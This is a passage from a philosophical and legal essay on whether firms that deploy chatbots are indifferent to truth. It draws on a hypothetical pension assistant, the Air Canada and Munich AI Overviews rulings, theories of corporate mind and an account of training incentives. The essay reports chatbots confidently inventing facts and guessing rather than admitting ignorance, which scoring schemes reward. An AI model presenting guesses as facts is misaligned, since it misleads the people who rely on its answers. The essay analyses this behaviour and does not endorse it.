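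The dispute is also about what a chatbot is for. Hicks and his colleagues take its primary function to be imitating human speech. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, replies using several philosophical theories of function, including Larry Wright's (1973). On Wright's theory, roughly, a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. By that standard, the pension assistant's function is to answer questions about pensions, because that is why the firm put it on the website. The firm did not need a program that imitates people for its own sake. When the assistant gives a false answer, it therefore fails to do its job, and if the firm does not care about such failures, it does not care whether its product works.

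### Checking the answer

In a 2024 reply in the same journal as the original paper, the philosopher Sarah Fisher agrees that chatbots can bullshit, but doubts that they do so in quite the way Frankfurt described. She argues that even if indifference is just the absence of an attitude, a program without intentions may not be a speaker, and only a speaker can be indifferent to whether what it says is true. She therefore proposes a definition that mentions neither attitudes nor speakers. A system engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a request for facts without having assessed whether its answer is true.

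In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It replied with an anecdote set in the summer of 1992, with photographers present and Major emerging soaked and smiling. When she repeated the prompt in November, it answered that there was no record of any such incident. She took this as a sign that ChatGPT had started checking its answers. Two replies are weak evidence for that, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently by chance, but they illustrate what she means by checking. The check can come after a draft is finished, as when a second program compares it with reference texts, or earlier, as when the system retrieves a passage or passes a calculation to other software. It still counts as a check if it fails or relies on poor sources.

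We learn more about the developer from this test than from the argument by cases, because someone decides whether a product includes a check. If the pension assistant answers without consulting the current rules, a person at the firm or its supplier either chose that or never considered it. But the test is easy to pass. The firm could make the assistant consult a table everyone knew was five years out of date. The assistant would no longer count as mindlessly bullshitting, but the firm would look worse than before.

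### Judging the output

Other critics would judge a chatbot's answers rather than the process that produced them. *Output first*, a conference talk (Wyatt, 2026), sets out three reasons that David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan gave for this in 2025. First, models that developers have fine-tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Second, comparing a chatbot with a human bullshitter credits the chatbot with too much, since the human could have cared about the truth and it is doubtful that the chatbot could. Third, the argument of Hicks and his colleagues implies that everything a chatbot produces is bullshit. Wyatt illustrates the third reason with two cases. ChatGPT lists five philosophy articles, none of which exists, and the chatbot Claude reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws that its author had missed. People would naturally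 call the list bullshit, but not the review.

Wyatt builds on Florian Cova's example of a tourist in Nice who points at a line on a menu. The waiter explains that it is "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", and the tourist later receives sardines in oil. Whoever wrote the menu meant the name to correspond to the dish, and so was not indifferent to truth, but the description still seems to be bullshit. On Wyatt's own definition, an assertion that someone offers as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it does not further any of the inquiry's aims.

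On this definition, the answer of 55 is bullshit because it does not help the widow find out when she can draw the pension. But a wrong answer from a careful human adviser who had misread a table would be bullshit too, which suggests that the definition misses what made bullshit objectionable. It identifies unhelpful answers, which people can give even when they care a great deal about the truth.

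Wyatt also defines bullshitting as carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. The pension assistant gets 96 percent of its answers right, so by this standard it is not bullshitting even when it gives the widow her answer. It would not be bullshitting even if it were wrong 45 percent of the time, though a firm that knowingly sold such an assistant would have a lot to explain. A low error rate is some evidence that a company cares about accuracy, but we have no reason to expect the company's attitude to change when the error rate reaches 50 percent.

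The most useful part of Wyatt's talk for judging a company is about dispositions. Suppose a model's training material consists entirely of medical articles from 2000 to 2025, and its developer has trained it to answer every question directly. If someone asks it when Sally Hemings, a woman enslaved by Thomas Jefferson, was born, it will tend to make up a year. A second model's training material includes plenty on early American history, and its developer has trained it to answer directly only when it has information on the subject. Wyatt says that the first model is disposed to produce bullshit in this context and the second is not. The difference comes partly from the training material and partly from each developer's decision about whether the model should ever decline to answer.

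### Speaking for a company

*Chatbot Apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) discusses how chatbots tend to produce outputs that look like assertions but have no connection to the truth. If the program's sentences only look like assertions, the program has not told the widow anything. The firm might still have told her something, because companies always speak through an intermediary, such as a press officer or a printed leaflet.

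Neri Marsili's *Group Assertions and Group Lies* discusses two ways in which a group can make an assertion. Its members can do it together, like demonstrators chanting a slogan, or a spokesperson can do it for them. Jennifer Lackey's account of the second way, which she calls authority-based, applies to statements within some domain, such as the firm's pension products. The group asserts something in that domain if and only if a spokesperson:

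1. reasonably intends to convey it through the content of what she says or writes;
2. has the authority to convey information in that domain; and
3. acts in virtue of that authority as the group's representative.

Nobody at the pension firm approved the sentence about drawing the pension at 55, or even knew the assistant would produce it. On Lackey's account, this does not matter much. Spokespeople often improvise answers to unexpected questions, and these commit the company even though no director has seen them. The spokesperson only needs the authority to speak for the company, which a group can give in many ways besides a formal appointment. The firm seems to have given the assistant something very similar by putting it on its website under the firm's name and inviting customers to ask about pensions.

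The first condition is harder to meet. If the program intends nothing, it does not intend to convey that the age is 55. The firm's managers did not intend to convey that either. They intended only that the program should convey whatever answer it produced. A defender of the account could say that this general intention is enough. Banks send millions of statements that no employee has read, and if a statement shows a balance of £400, the bank has told the customer that she has £400. It would be strange for the bank to reply that no one intended to convey that figure.

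No one at the pension firm had in mind what the assistant would tell the widow, or could have worked it out in advance. A company can make an assertion with either of these features. No person has in mind the figure on a bank statement, although the bank knows the rule its computer uses to calculate it, and no one can predict exactly what a press officer will say. It is not obvious why the two features should be acceptable separately but not together, unless it is because a press officer can notice when she is about to go beyond what she knows.

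Marsili thinks Lackey's account is too broad. In his example, a company called Nicotella knows that the batteries of its e-cigarettes can explode, and its advertisements state only that the smoke is safe. The company intends people to conclude that the whole device is safe, so on Lackey's account it has asserted that, even though it has only implied it. Marsili holds that asserting something requires explicitly presenting it as true and committing to its truth. Whoever makes this commitment becomes responsible for giving reasons if the claim is challenged, and liable to criticism or other social sanctions if it proves false. A spokesperson asserts something for a group by making this commitment on the group's behalf, with the authority to do so.

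A program can hardly undertake anything, so on a strict reading of Marsili's conditions, the assistant is not a spokesperson. But the commitment is supposed to belong to the group, and a company can commit itself in advance. The owner of a vending machine offers to sell a drink at the displayed price, though the machine has no intentions and the owner may be asleep. Similarly, by opening the assistant to customers, the pension firm could be taking responsibility for the assistant's answers before knowing what they are. Marsili mentions the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the animator, who physically produces the words, the author, who selects them, and the principal, who is responsible for what they express. In these terms, the program is the animator and perhaps the author of the answer, and the firm is the principal.

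On these accounts, if someone asks a general-purpose chatbot for a speech in the voice of a man who thinks the Earth is flat, the company that runs it has not asserted that the Earth is flat, because it has presented nothing as true. If someone asks the same chatbot for the capital of Australia, the company may have made an assertion, depending on how it presents such answers and on any disclaimers. The accounts also distinguish the deployer from the developer. If the pension firm rents its model from a laboratory, the firm, not the laboratory, invited the widow to ask. The laboratory has probably told the firm things about the model, but it has told the widow nothing.

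### Two rulings on ownership

Courts have begun to decide who is speaking when a chatbot says something false. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the reduction for travel that had already taken place. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, and Air Canada refused.

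The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. He also held that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

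The conversation took place shortly before the public release of ChatGPT, and the decision does not establish what kind of program the chatbot was. The Munich Regional Court I considered Google's AI Overviews, which do generate their own text and appear above the ordinary search results. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* recounts that, for certain searches that included the word "scam", an overview stated that a publishing house and its subsidiary were known for dubious business practices. According to PPC Land's translation of the judgment (2026), the overview also alleged that one of them lured customers into subscription traps and demanded money from people who had already paid.

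On 28 May 2026, in case 26 O 869/26, the court ruled against Google on most of the publishers' claims. The headnotes to the judgment, LG München I (2026), state that the overviews are Google's own content rather than mere search results, that Google is directly liable for them, and that it cannot rely on the protection European law gives to hosts and search engines. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports the court's reasons: the overviews use their own words, they contain claims found in none of the sources, and people they defamed would have no remedy if the law treated the overviews like search results. Google had argued that users were responsible for checking the results, but the court rejected this, much as Rivers had rejected the idea that Moffatt should have compared two parts of a website.

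*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the decision is an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said in June that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026), so a higher court may disagree. German law is also unsettled. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the ruling with another German decision that approached the question differently, and concludes that if the output counts as the provider's own statement, the provider is in principle liable as if it had written the text itself.

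The court's first two reasons bear on who was speaking. If the accusation of subscription traps appeared in none of the web pages that the overview drew on, then Google was not passing on someone else's accusation, and either Google made it or nobody did. The third reason, that victims would otherwise have no remedy, is a good reason to hold Google liable for the sentence, but it is not evidence that Google said it. On Marsili's account, a company makes an assertion only if it undertakes a commitment, and a court can impose liability on a company that never undertook one.

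The overview is also a problem for Fisher's test. It drew on web pages, the kind of retrieval she thinks can stop a system from bullshitting, but it still produced accusations that none of them contained. Retrieval helps only if it controls what the system writes.

Air Canada's web page gave the correct policy, so the airline presumably believed it, but its chatbot stated the opposite. If the chatbot's statement was the airline's own, Air Canada asserted something it believed to be false. This seems to make the airline a liar on Marsili's view that a group can lie without intending to deceive anyone, although nothing suggests more than a mistake. The natural reply is that the chatbot's answer was like a slip of the tongue. If a press officer reads out the "60" in her notes as "55", the company has made a false statement and should correct it, but it has not lied.

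Neither decision found that a company was indifferent to truth. Rivers asked only whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care, and German courts can grant an injunction like the one in Munich without finding fault. Some American defamation suits, however, depend on what the publisher knew or suspected.

### Careless speech and careless supply

A critic of the pension firm can make the charge in two ways. The first is to say that the firm speaks carelessly through the assistant. On this view, the firm told the widow that she could draw the pension at 55, through an arrangement in which the truth made no difference to what she would hear. To defend this version, the critic needs an account of group assertion that covers the assistant, such as Lackey's, with a general intention in place of a specific one, or Marsili's, with a commitment the firm makes in advance. The *Moffatt* decision lends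 some support, at least where a company answers questions about its own products on its own website.

On the other view, the assistant is a product, not the firm's voice, and the firm supplied it without caring whether its answers were true. A company that sells thermometers does not tell a mother that her child has a fever. But it is indifferent to the truth of what its thermometers show if it never finds out whether they read two degrees too high, and would sell them for the same reasons if they did. This fits the definition of indifference to truth, which covers causing something to be said as well as saying it. The view also applies to a laboratory that rents out its model and never deals with the public. It does not depend on whether programs or companies can make assertions, so it would still hold if Google won its appeal.

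The same mistake has different consequences under the two versions. If the firm was speaking, it told the widow something false and owes her a correction even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, just as a newspaper should correct a false report whether or not its editors were careless. Whether the firm was indifferent to the truth is a separate question. If the firm was only supplying a product, the answer of 55 is one of the forty failures in a thousand that it already knew about, and the complaint has to be about its decision to supply the assistant in that condition.

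## Can a company's attitude be read from its systems and procedures?

A critic still has to show what the pension firm's attitude was, whether the firm spoke carelessly or supplied a careless product. Judges have long faced a similar problem, because companies can commit many crimes and civil wrongs that require a guilty state of mind. They have usually solved it by finding a person whose state of mind can count as the company's.

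### Finding a guilty person

The main English rule, as it stood in 2022, identifies a company with the few people who are its "directing mind and will", normally the directors and perhaps some other senior officers. In *Catching the corporate conscience*, the Australian law professor Elise Bant argues that this works reasonably well for small, simple companies but not for large ones, where the knowledge that matters is often spread among employees below board level. The company can then avoid liability if its directors remain ignorant. The pension firm's directors never saw the answer of 55, and they may not have seen the test results.

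American courts look further down the hierarchy, imputing an employee's state of mind to the company under the doctrine of *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, explains in Oxford Law Blogs' *problem algorithmic corporate misconduct* (2019) why this fails when an algorithm makes the decision. The algorithm is not an employee and has no state of mind to impute. Prosecutors can sometimes find a guilty programmer instead, but many important statutes require knowledge or purpose, and the programmer may only have been careless. Algorithms that learn for themselves can also cause harm when everyone involved is innocent, as when competing shops' pricing programs all settle on the same inflated price. Diamantis fears that companies will automate too early because doing so protects them from liability.

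A third approach adds up what different employees know. A US appeals court accepted a version of it in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Suppose one person at the pension firm knows that four percent of the assistant's answers are false, another knows that the rules for widows have changed, and a third knows that customers rarely check what they read. Together they know that the firm will probably mislead some widows, though perhaps none of them has realized it. Bant notes in *Rethinking Public Responsibility* that critics call this method unprincipled, and that it becomes less practical as machines take over the work. Nobody at the firm knew even part of what the assistant would tell this widow. Adding up knowledge is also not enough to show indifference, because a firm can know all about its errors and be working hard to correct them.

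### Systems intentionality

Bant instead looks for a company's state of mind in the way it does things, an approach she calls systems intentionality. She builds on work by French, and by List and Pettit, on how organizations make decisions.

Bant argues that a cook who follows a cake recipe shows that she means to make a cake, and must know what flour is and how to beat eggs. We can tell this without knowing anything else about her, even if a programmable food processor does some of the work. Companies depend on such methods even more than cooks do, because they have no natural memory and their staff come and go. In Bant's view, a company's systems, policies and practices both reveal its state of mind and embody it.

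A company that runs a system therefore intends the conduct that makes up the system. If the system is the kind that would produce a certain result, and it always or usually does, a court may conclude that the company intended the result as well. The company also knows whatever it must know for the system to work. It can still make mistakes, but mistake becomes harder to plead the longer the system runs. A cook whose cakes come out as pancakes once or twice has probably made a mistake, but if she has been selling the pancakes for months, she intends to make them.

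The system that counts is the one the company actually runs, which may differ from the one in its handbook. Ten employees of the British company Action 4 Employment pleaded guilty to, or were convicted of, offences over false documents for a government training scheme. Its chief executive said the company had a zero-tolerance policy towards fraud. Bant would want to know how the company trained its staff, what targets it set, whether it rewarded staff for meeting them dishonestly, and how it responded when it found out about the dishonesty.

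Bant's main example is AMP, an Australian financial group that charged dead customers for life insurance and financial advice between 2015 and 2019. An automated system took the fees, and AMP had no working procedure for stopping it when a customer died. Executives at several Australian financial companies had described similar charges as administrative errors. Bant replies that AMP's system seems to have been working as designed. A life insurer knows that its customers will die and that dead customers do not need advice. Even if AMP overlooked the problem at first, she argues, its continued failure to audit the payments arguably reflects "an intentional decision not to 'care' about the accuracy of payments". AMP also kept taking fees after people had told it about the problem.

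This is very close to the charge against the pension firm, except that it concerns answers rather than payments. Bant probably goes too far in calling the missing audit a decision, since it may not have occurred to anyone at AMP to have one. But this matters less for a charge of indifference than for one of dishonesty, because people can fail to care about something without deciding not to.

The pension assistant also differs from AMP's system in that it usually gives correct answers, whereas AMP's system was bound to charge people who had died. This helps the firm, because by Bant's test for an intended result, it seems to have intended the correct answers. The critic has a better argument that the firm was reckless about the wrong ones. Bant thinks a court can find recklessness from a system if the company foresaw the harm, either because the risk was obvious or because the harm kept happening,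 and it was unreasonable to carry on.

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that ran from 2016 to 2020, is a closer parallel because it produced false statements. Bant describes how it divided welfare recipients' annual income by 26, treated the result as their income for each fortnight, and told them on that basis that they owed money. Imagine someone who earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The scheme would calculate her income as $500 a fortnight while she was on benefits. Many people are on welfare because their income is unstable, so the method was unreliable for the people the government used it on. Ministers and senior officials later said that they had not understood the system, but anyone could have found the flaw with simple arithmetic. The errors of a language model are harder to predict from its design, so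 a firm that uses one has to test it to find out how often it is wrong.

The High Court of Australia endorsed this kind of reasoning in 2024, in *Productivity Partners v. ACCC*. According to Bant, the case concerned a vocational college that had removed safeguards against enrolling unsuitable students, which increased its revenue. The judges treated the company as directly responsible for its system without attributing any individual's state of mind to it. They were applying a statute on unconscionable business conduct. Bant reads their reasoning as general, but courts may not extend it to every wrong that requires a guilty mind.

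### The extended corporate mind

Diamantis (2020) reaches a similar position in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, drawing on the philosophy of mind. Some philosophers hold that a person's mind can include things outside the brain, such as a notebook or a calculator, if they help enough with remembering or thinking. Diamantis applies this idea to companies and argues that the law must sometimes treat them as if they know the information on their servers and intend the decisions of their automated systems.

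He proposes a rule of parity that would not require lawmakers to believe in robot minds. If a company uses an algorithm to do an employee's job, the law should treat the company as having the same state of mind as one whose employees behaved in the same way. Suppose the pension firm had used clerks instead of the assistant. If the clerks looked up every answer and got four percent wrong, we would probably think that the firm employed ordinary, fallible people. If the firm had told them to answer every question at once, from memory, in a confident voice, we would think worse of it, even if they also got only four percent wrong. So to apply the rule, we need to know how the assistant produced its answers as well as how many were false.

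Diamantis's later paper *Employed Algorithms* (2022) suggests holding a company liable for an algorithm as if it were a human employee, provided that the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. This could apply to the pension firm and to the laboratory that supplies its model, since both profit from the assistant and each controls part of it. The test identifies who should answer for the harm, but it doesn't show what their attitude was, because a company can take great care over something it controls and profits from.

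### Putting a number on what a company knows

If a company knew everything on its servers, it would know the contents of millions of emails that nobody could ever find. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, avoids this by making a company's knowledge of a fact depend on how quickly and reliably the company can establish it. Each procedure for doing so gets a score between 0 and 1:

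score = (1 − total error) ÷ (1 + time taken ÷ reference time)

The reference time depends on the context. The company's score is that of its best available procedure, and the company counts as knowing the fact if this reaches a threshold that reflects the stakes or the legal standard. The total error combines mistakes in finding documents, in generating an answer from them and in checking the answer, on the assumption that these occur independently:

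total error = 1 − (1 − retrieval error) × (1 − generation error) × (1 − checking error)

Suppose the pension firm has a search tool that could have looked up the widow's pension age in the current rules. The tool retrieves the wrong rule 5 percent of the time, misstates the rule 4 percent of the time, and makes a checking error 2 percent of the time. The chance that all three steps succeed is 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98, or about 0.894. If the search takes two seconds and the reference time is ten, the score is 0.894 ÷ (1 + 2/10), or about 0.75. This is above a threshold of 0.7, so the firm had the capacity to know that her pension age was 60.

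Perrier connects the scores to legal categories. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a good enough procedure. It has constructive knowledge, meaning it ought to have known, if it could have run one but didn't. It is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoided a quick and accurate check. It is reckless if it relied on a procedure despite clear evidence that the procedure was unreliable. Perrier would also count launching a high-stakes system with no testing as evidence of recklessness.

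Perrier tried the measure on two imaginary companies searching 62 invented documents, some of which used euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price fixing. LegacyCorp searched for keywords, while ModernCorp searched by meaning and had a language model read the results. On two of the four tasks, the keyword search missed necessary documents and scored zero. On another, both companies got the right answer, but LegacyCorp took 5.90 seconds and scored 0.63, while ModernCorp took 2.06 seconds and scored 0.83. With a threshold of 0.7, only ModernCorp counted as knowing the fact.

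It is hard to believe that a company doesn't know something it can correctly look up in six seconds. The scores correspond to a reference time of about ten seconds. With one minute instead, LegacyCorp would have scored 0.91 and passed easily, so the result depends heavily on the choice of reference time. The formula also counts the mistakes a checker makes but not the ones it catches. Removing the checking step would raise the pension firm's score from 0.75 to 0.76, even if this saved no time, unless we counted the missing check as an error in itself.

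Perrier's advice on test results is more useful. A measured error rate is only an estimate, so a company should work with a cautious upper limit. For a thousand test questions and 95 percent confidence, one standard formula adds the square root of (ln 20 ÷ 2,000), or about 3.9 percentage points, to the measured rate. The pension firm, with forty false answers in a thousand, could then be confident only that the true rate is below about 7.9 percent. Managers who cared about accuracy would want to know whether they could accept that figure too.

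None of this measures whether the firm cared, but if the firm could have checked an answer in two seconds, it can't easily claim that checking was too slow.

### Effects that nobody intended

The most obvious objection to judging companies by their systems is that systems have effects nobody wanted. Bant accepts that accidents happen, such as when an employee presses the wrong button or a programmer makes an error in turning a procedure into code. In a 2022 decision about AMP companies, the Federal Court of Australia accepted that a coding error had led to fees for no service, though Bant notes that the failure to notice and correct it added to the blame. In general, she argues that the company running the system should have to produce evidence of a mistake, and that this gets harder when the harm continues and the company does nothing.

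This is a good reply to a company that calls everything an error, but it doesn't show that a company intends all the regular effects of its systems. Some chemotherapy drugs usually make patients' hair fall out, and hospitals use them without intending that result. Their response shows this, because they warn patients, may offer them a cooling cap, and would prefer an equally effective drug without the side effect. If the pension firm similarly looks for false answers and pays to reduce them, the fact that they occur regularly is not evidence of indifference.

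It is also unclear where a system begins and ends. AMP's fee deductions look like a simple billing program on their own, but like something worse if we include the lack of an audit. Bant recognizes that someone has to choose the right level of generality. A critic could abuse this choice, because every company lacks some safeguard that would have prevented the harm. A missing safeguard is stronger evidence of the company's attitude if the company once had it and removed it, as the Australian college did, or if someone proposed it and the company refused, because we then know that the company considered the matter.

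Some lawyers would rather not ask about a company's state of mind. Under strict liability, a company is legally responsible for certain harms whatever it knew or intended. Bant agrees that strict liability is useful, but points out that it expresses less condemnation than a finding that the company acted knowingly. Australian judges also tend to ask what a company knew and intended when setting a fine, even if the offence itself does not require them to.

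Another worry is that courts would be inferring a company's state of mind in a way that only makes sense for humans. Bant answers that the system embodies the company's state of mind, so courts don't need to infer one hidden elsewhere. This makes the theory easier to apply, but it will not persuade anyone who, like Ludwig, doubts that companies have minds.

### Corporate character

A firm might launch one product carelessly because of an unusual deadline. If it does the same with every product, we start to think that this is what the firm is like. Philosophers call a trait that gets in the way of knowledge an epistemic vice, and some of them attribute such vices to organizations. The philosopher Marco Meyer (2023), in *The epistemic vices of corporations*, describes four that Baird and Calvard proposed in 2019 as common causes of organizational wrongdoing:

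1. Epistemic malevolence is wilful opposition to other people's knowledge, and often leads to deceiving them or hiding things from them.
2. Epistemic insouciance is the indifference that Cassam described, and shows itself in uncritically keeping one's beliefs when the evidence is against them.
3. Epistemic hubris is an inflated pride in what one knows.
4. Epistemic injustice is wronging people as sources of knowledge, for example by taking women's contributions less seriously than men's.

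The pension firm would show hubris if its engineers ignored an actuary's corrections because they were sure they knew better. It would commit epistemic injustice if it dismissed complaints from elderly widows because it assumed they were confused.

Insouciance and malevolence can both leave the public believing something false, but they require almost opposite attitudes to the facts. The tobacco companies that paid for research to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking were malevolent. So was Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Its engineers had to know what the cars really emitted, and they would not have needed the software if the cars had been clean. An insouciant carmaker would have printed a low emissions figure in the brochure without measuring the cars' emissions.

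A firm can also move from one vice to the other. The pension firm is insouciant if it never looks at its error rate. If it looks, dislikes the figure and tells customers the assistant is almost never wrong, it has begun to deceive them, and it is malevolent if it makes a habit of this.

Philosophers disagree about whether such vices require a bad motive. Meyer reports that Miranda Fricker thinks a collective vice of character requires the members to be jointly committed to a bad motive. Adam Carter and Fernando Broncano-Berrocal reply that this would rule out vices such as intellectual laziness, and that it is enough for the group to lack a commitment to good motives. Their view suits indifference better, since hardly anyone commits to not caring. On Boudewijn de Bruin and Barend de Rooij's structural account, which Meyer also discusses, a virtuous organization supports good thinking, has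 remedies for bad thinking, and chooses people with the virtues their jobs require. A critic could check for each of these at the pension firm by asking whether testers have enough time, whether anyone can stop a launch, and whether the firm hires people who know about pensions.

### What employees complain about

Meyer wanted to find out which epistemic vices companies have, rather than borrow a list from the study of individuals. He took his method from psychologists, who derived the "big five" personality traits partly by studying the words people use to describe each other. His data came from 1.3 million reviews of 868 American companies, posted from 2008 to 2020 on Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers anonymously. He used only the comments about what was wrong with each company.

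From the 960 most common adjectives, Meyer and two other researchers picked out 82 that criticized how an organization deals with information, such as "disorganized" and "rigid". A computer model trained on the reviews added the five words closest in meaning to each adjective, including common misspellings. Meyer counted how often each group of words appeared in each company's reviews, then used factor analysis, a statistical technique, to find which groups tended to rise and fall together. He discarded the groups that did not fit clearly into one pattern. The remaining 31 formed six clusters, which he named incompetence, unreliability, fragmentation, ambiguity, complexity and dishonesty. "Manipulative", "untrustworthy", "dishonest" and "deceptive", for instance, were in the same cluster.

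Meyer considers ambiguity and complexity vices that only a group can have. This supports the idea that a company can have faults that its members lack, although the study directly measures only what employees write.

Indifference is not among the six, even though Meyer cites earlier research that measured it in individuals. Its absence doesn't show that companies are rarely indifferent to truth. Employees mostly review what it is like to work somewhere, and a company can be frank with its staff while telling customers whatever sells. The method also counts single adjectives, so it could easily miss a reviewer's comment that nobody ever checked the figures. Indifference may also appear under other names, since a firm that doesn't care whether its records are right will probably strike its staff as unreliable or incompetent.

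The data have other limits. The companies are mostly large and all American, and Glassdoor does not systematically verify that reviewers worked where they say they did. The names of the six vices partly reflect Meyer's own judgment, though he read several hundred example sentences before choosing them. The study is best at showing what sorts of fault employees notice. We need to look at the decisions a particular firm made to judge whether it is indifferent to truth.

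### A counterfactual test

We can apply Stokke and Fallis's test to a company by asking whether it would have released its product for the same reasons if it had believed that the error rate was much higher. We can ask the same about what it trains its system towards and how much it spends on accuracy, and the answers may differ between these decisions.

Suppose the pension firm had found 400 false answers in its thousand test questions instead of 40.

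- **Release.** Two months before the test, the managers had agreed in writing not to launch with more than 100 false answers. They had already delayed another product under a similar rule. They would not have launched.
- **Training target.** Every month, the firm adjusts the assistant towards the answers that customers rate most highly. Nobody compares those answers with the pension rules. The firm would have done exactly the same with 400 errors.
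- **Budget.** The firm spends two percent of the assistant's expected sales on finding and correcting errors. It set this figure before the test and has no procedure for changing it. It would have spent the same amount.

The firm is not wholly indifferent to truth, because a bad enough result would have stopped the launch. But once the number of false answers is below the limit, none of these decisions depends on whether it is 40 or 90. A critic could fairly say that the firm cares about avoiding a disaster and not much about accuracy beyond that.

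Managers' later statements about what they would have done are poor evidence, since anyone facing a lawsuit will say they would have stopped. Documents from the time are better. To assess the release, a critic would want the dated launch criteria, the test reports, a list of who received them, and the minutes of the meeting that approved the launch. The instructions for training would show what the firm rewarded, and its contract with the supplier would show whether it had asked for accuracy. Budget requests, especially refused ones, are useful too. Bant also lists staff training materials, bonus schemes and complaints procedures among the evidence that has helped to prove a system in Australian courts.

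The best evidence comes from cases in which the error rate varied. Suppose that 100 of the thousand test questions were about widows' and widowers' pensions, and that the assistant got 22 percent of these wrong but only 2 percent of the other 900. If the firm sent bereaved customers to a human adviser, the difference mattered to it. If it had these figures and still treated all the questions alike, the critic has something close to experimental evidence that the firm was indifferent to whether the answers were true.

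A firm that never measured its error rate usually fails the test, because nobody would have noticed a higher rate. One exception would be a laboratory that released an early version of a system to a few hundred researchers and asked them to find its mistakes. It would have released that version even at an error rate of 40 percent, but its reason was to learn where the system goes wrong. The test therefore has to cover the firm's reasons as well as its decisions.

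Companies that expect outsiders to read their records will learn to write better ones. A launch limit means little if managers raise it whenever a product fails to meet it, so the critic should check whether the limit has ever delayed a launch. A small firm may have few records, but the critic can still look at what it did after the widow complained. If the firm corrected the answer she was given that same day and then checked what the assistant was telling other widows, it cared whether the answers were true, even if nobody had written that down before the launch.

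## Does training a model to sound right show that its maker does not care whether it is right?

Critics accuse the companies that build language models of doing on a larger scale what the pension firm does every month, when it adjusts its assistant towards the answers that customers rate most highly, true or not. Their argument goes:

1. Developers train language models to produce plausible text, whether or not it is true.
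2. They chose this target themselves.
3. A company that chooses plausibility as its target does not care about truth.

People often aim at a substitute for what they want while still caring about the real thing. A driving examiner judges learners on a forty-minute test because she can't observe all their future driving, and this doesn't suggest that she is indifferent to road safety. We would doubt that she cared about safety if she graded learners on how confident they looked when she could have assessed their driving. So whether training a model to sound right shows indifference to truth depends on what developers reward and what else they could have rewarded.

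### What each stage of training rewards

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, so it rewards the model as much for repeating a popular myth as for stating a fact, if people write the two equally often. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* article mostly by OpenAI researchers, includes a diagram that labels this stage "Optimizes plausibility, not correctness". The critics are therefore right about pretraining, but it is hard to see what else a developer could do at this stage. The training text has no labels that mark each statement as true or false, as OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out.

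In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a later stage of training, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers score highly. Whether this rewards truth depends on the raters. A rater who knows that the widow's pension age is 60 will reject an answer of 55, but one who doesn't know may well pick whichever answer sounds surer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns this preference.

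Many developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums and programming tasks. Code that fails its tests gets no reward, however convincing its explanation. This training aims at correctness, so the critics' description does not fit it. But a computer cannot easily check the answers to most of what people ask an assistant.

Critics also need to say whose choice they are criticizing. The laboratory that built the pension firm's model chose the pretraining and most of the later training, while the firm chose only the monthly adjustment.

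### Why guessing pays

The *Nature* article grew out of the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Their explanation begins with pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others. To make this precise, the authors use the model as a classifier, which counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They imagine testing this classifier on a mixture of valid statements and random errors, half of each, and prove that:

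model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − miscalibration

Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Miscalibration, roughly the gap between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies, is usually small after pretraining. So a model that cannot recognize the right date will produce wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

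A developer that cared about truth would get these errors too, so they are not evidence of indifference. But they need not reach the customer. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no false statements, and later training could teach a model to say it when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues think the usual way of scoring models discourages this.

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 percent chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. Guessing would pay even at 1 percent. Now suppose that each wrong answer costs L points. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is:

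p − L × (1 − p)

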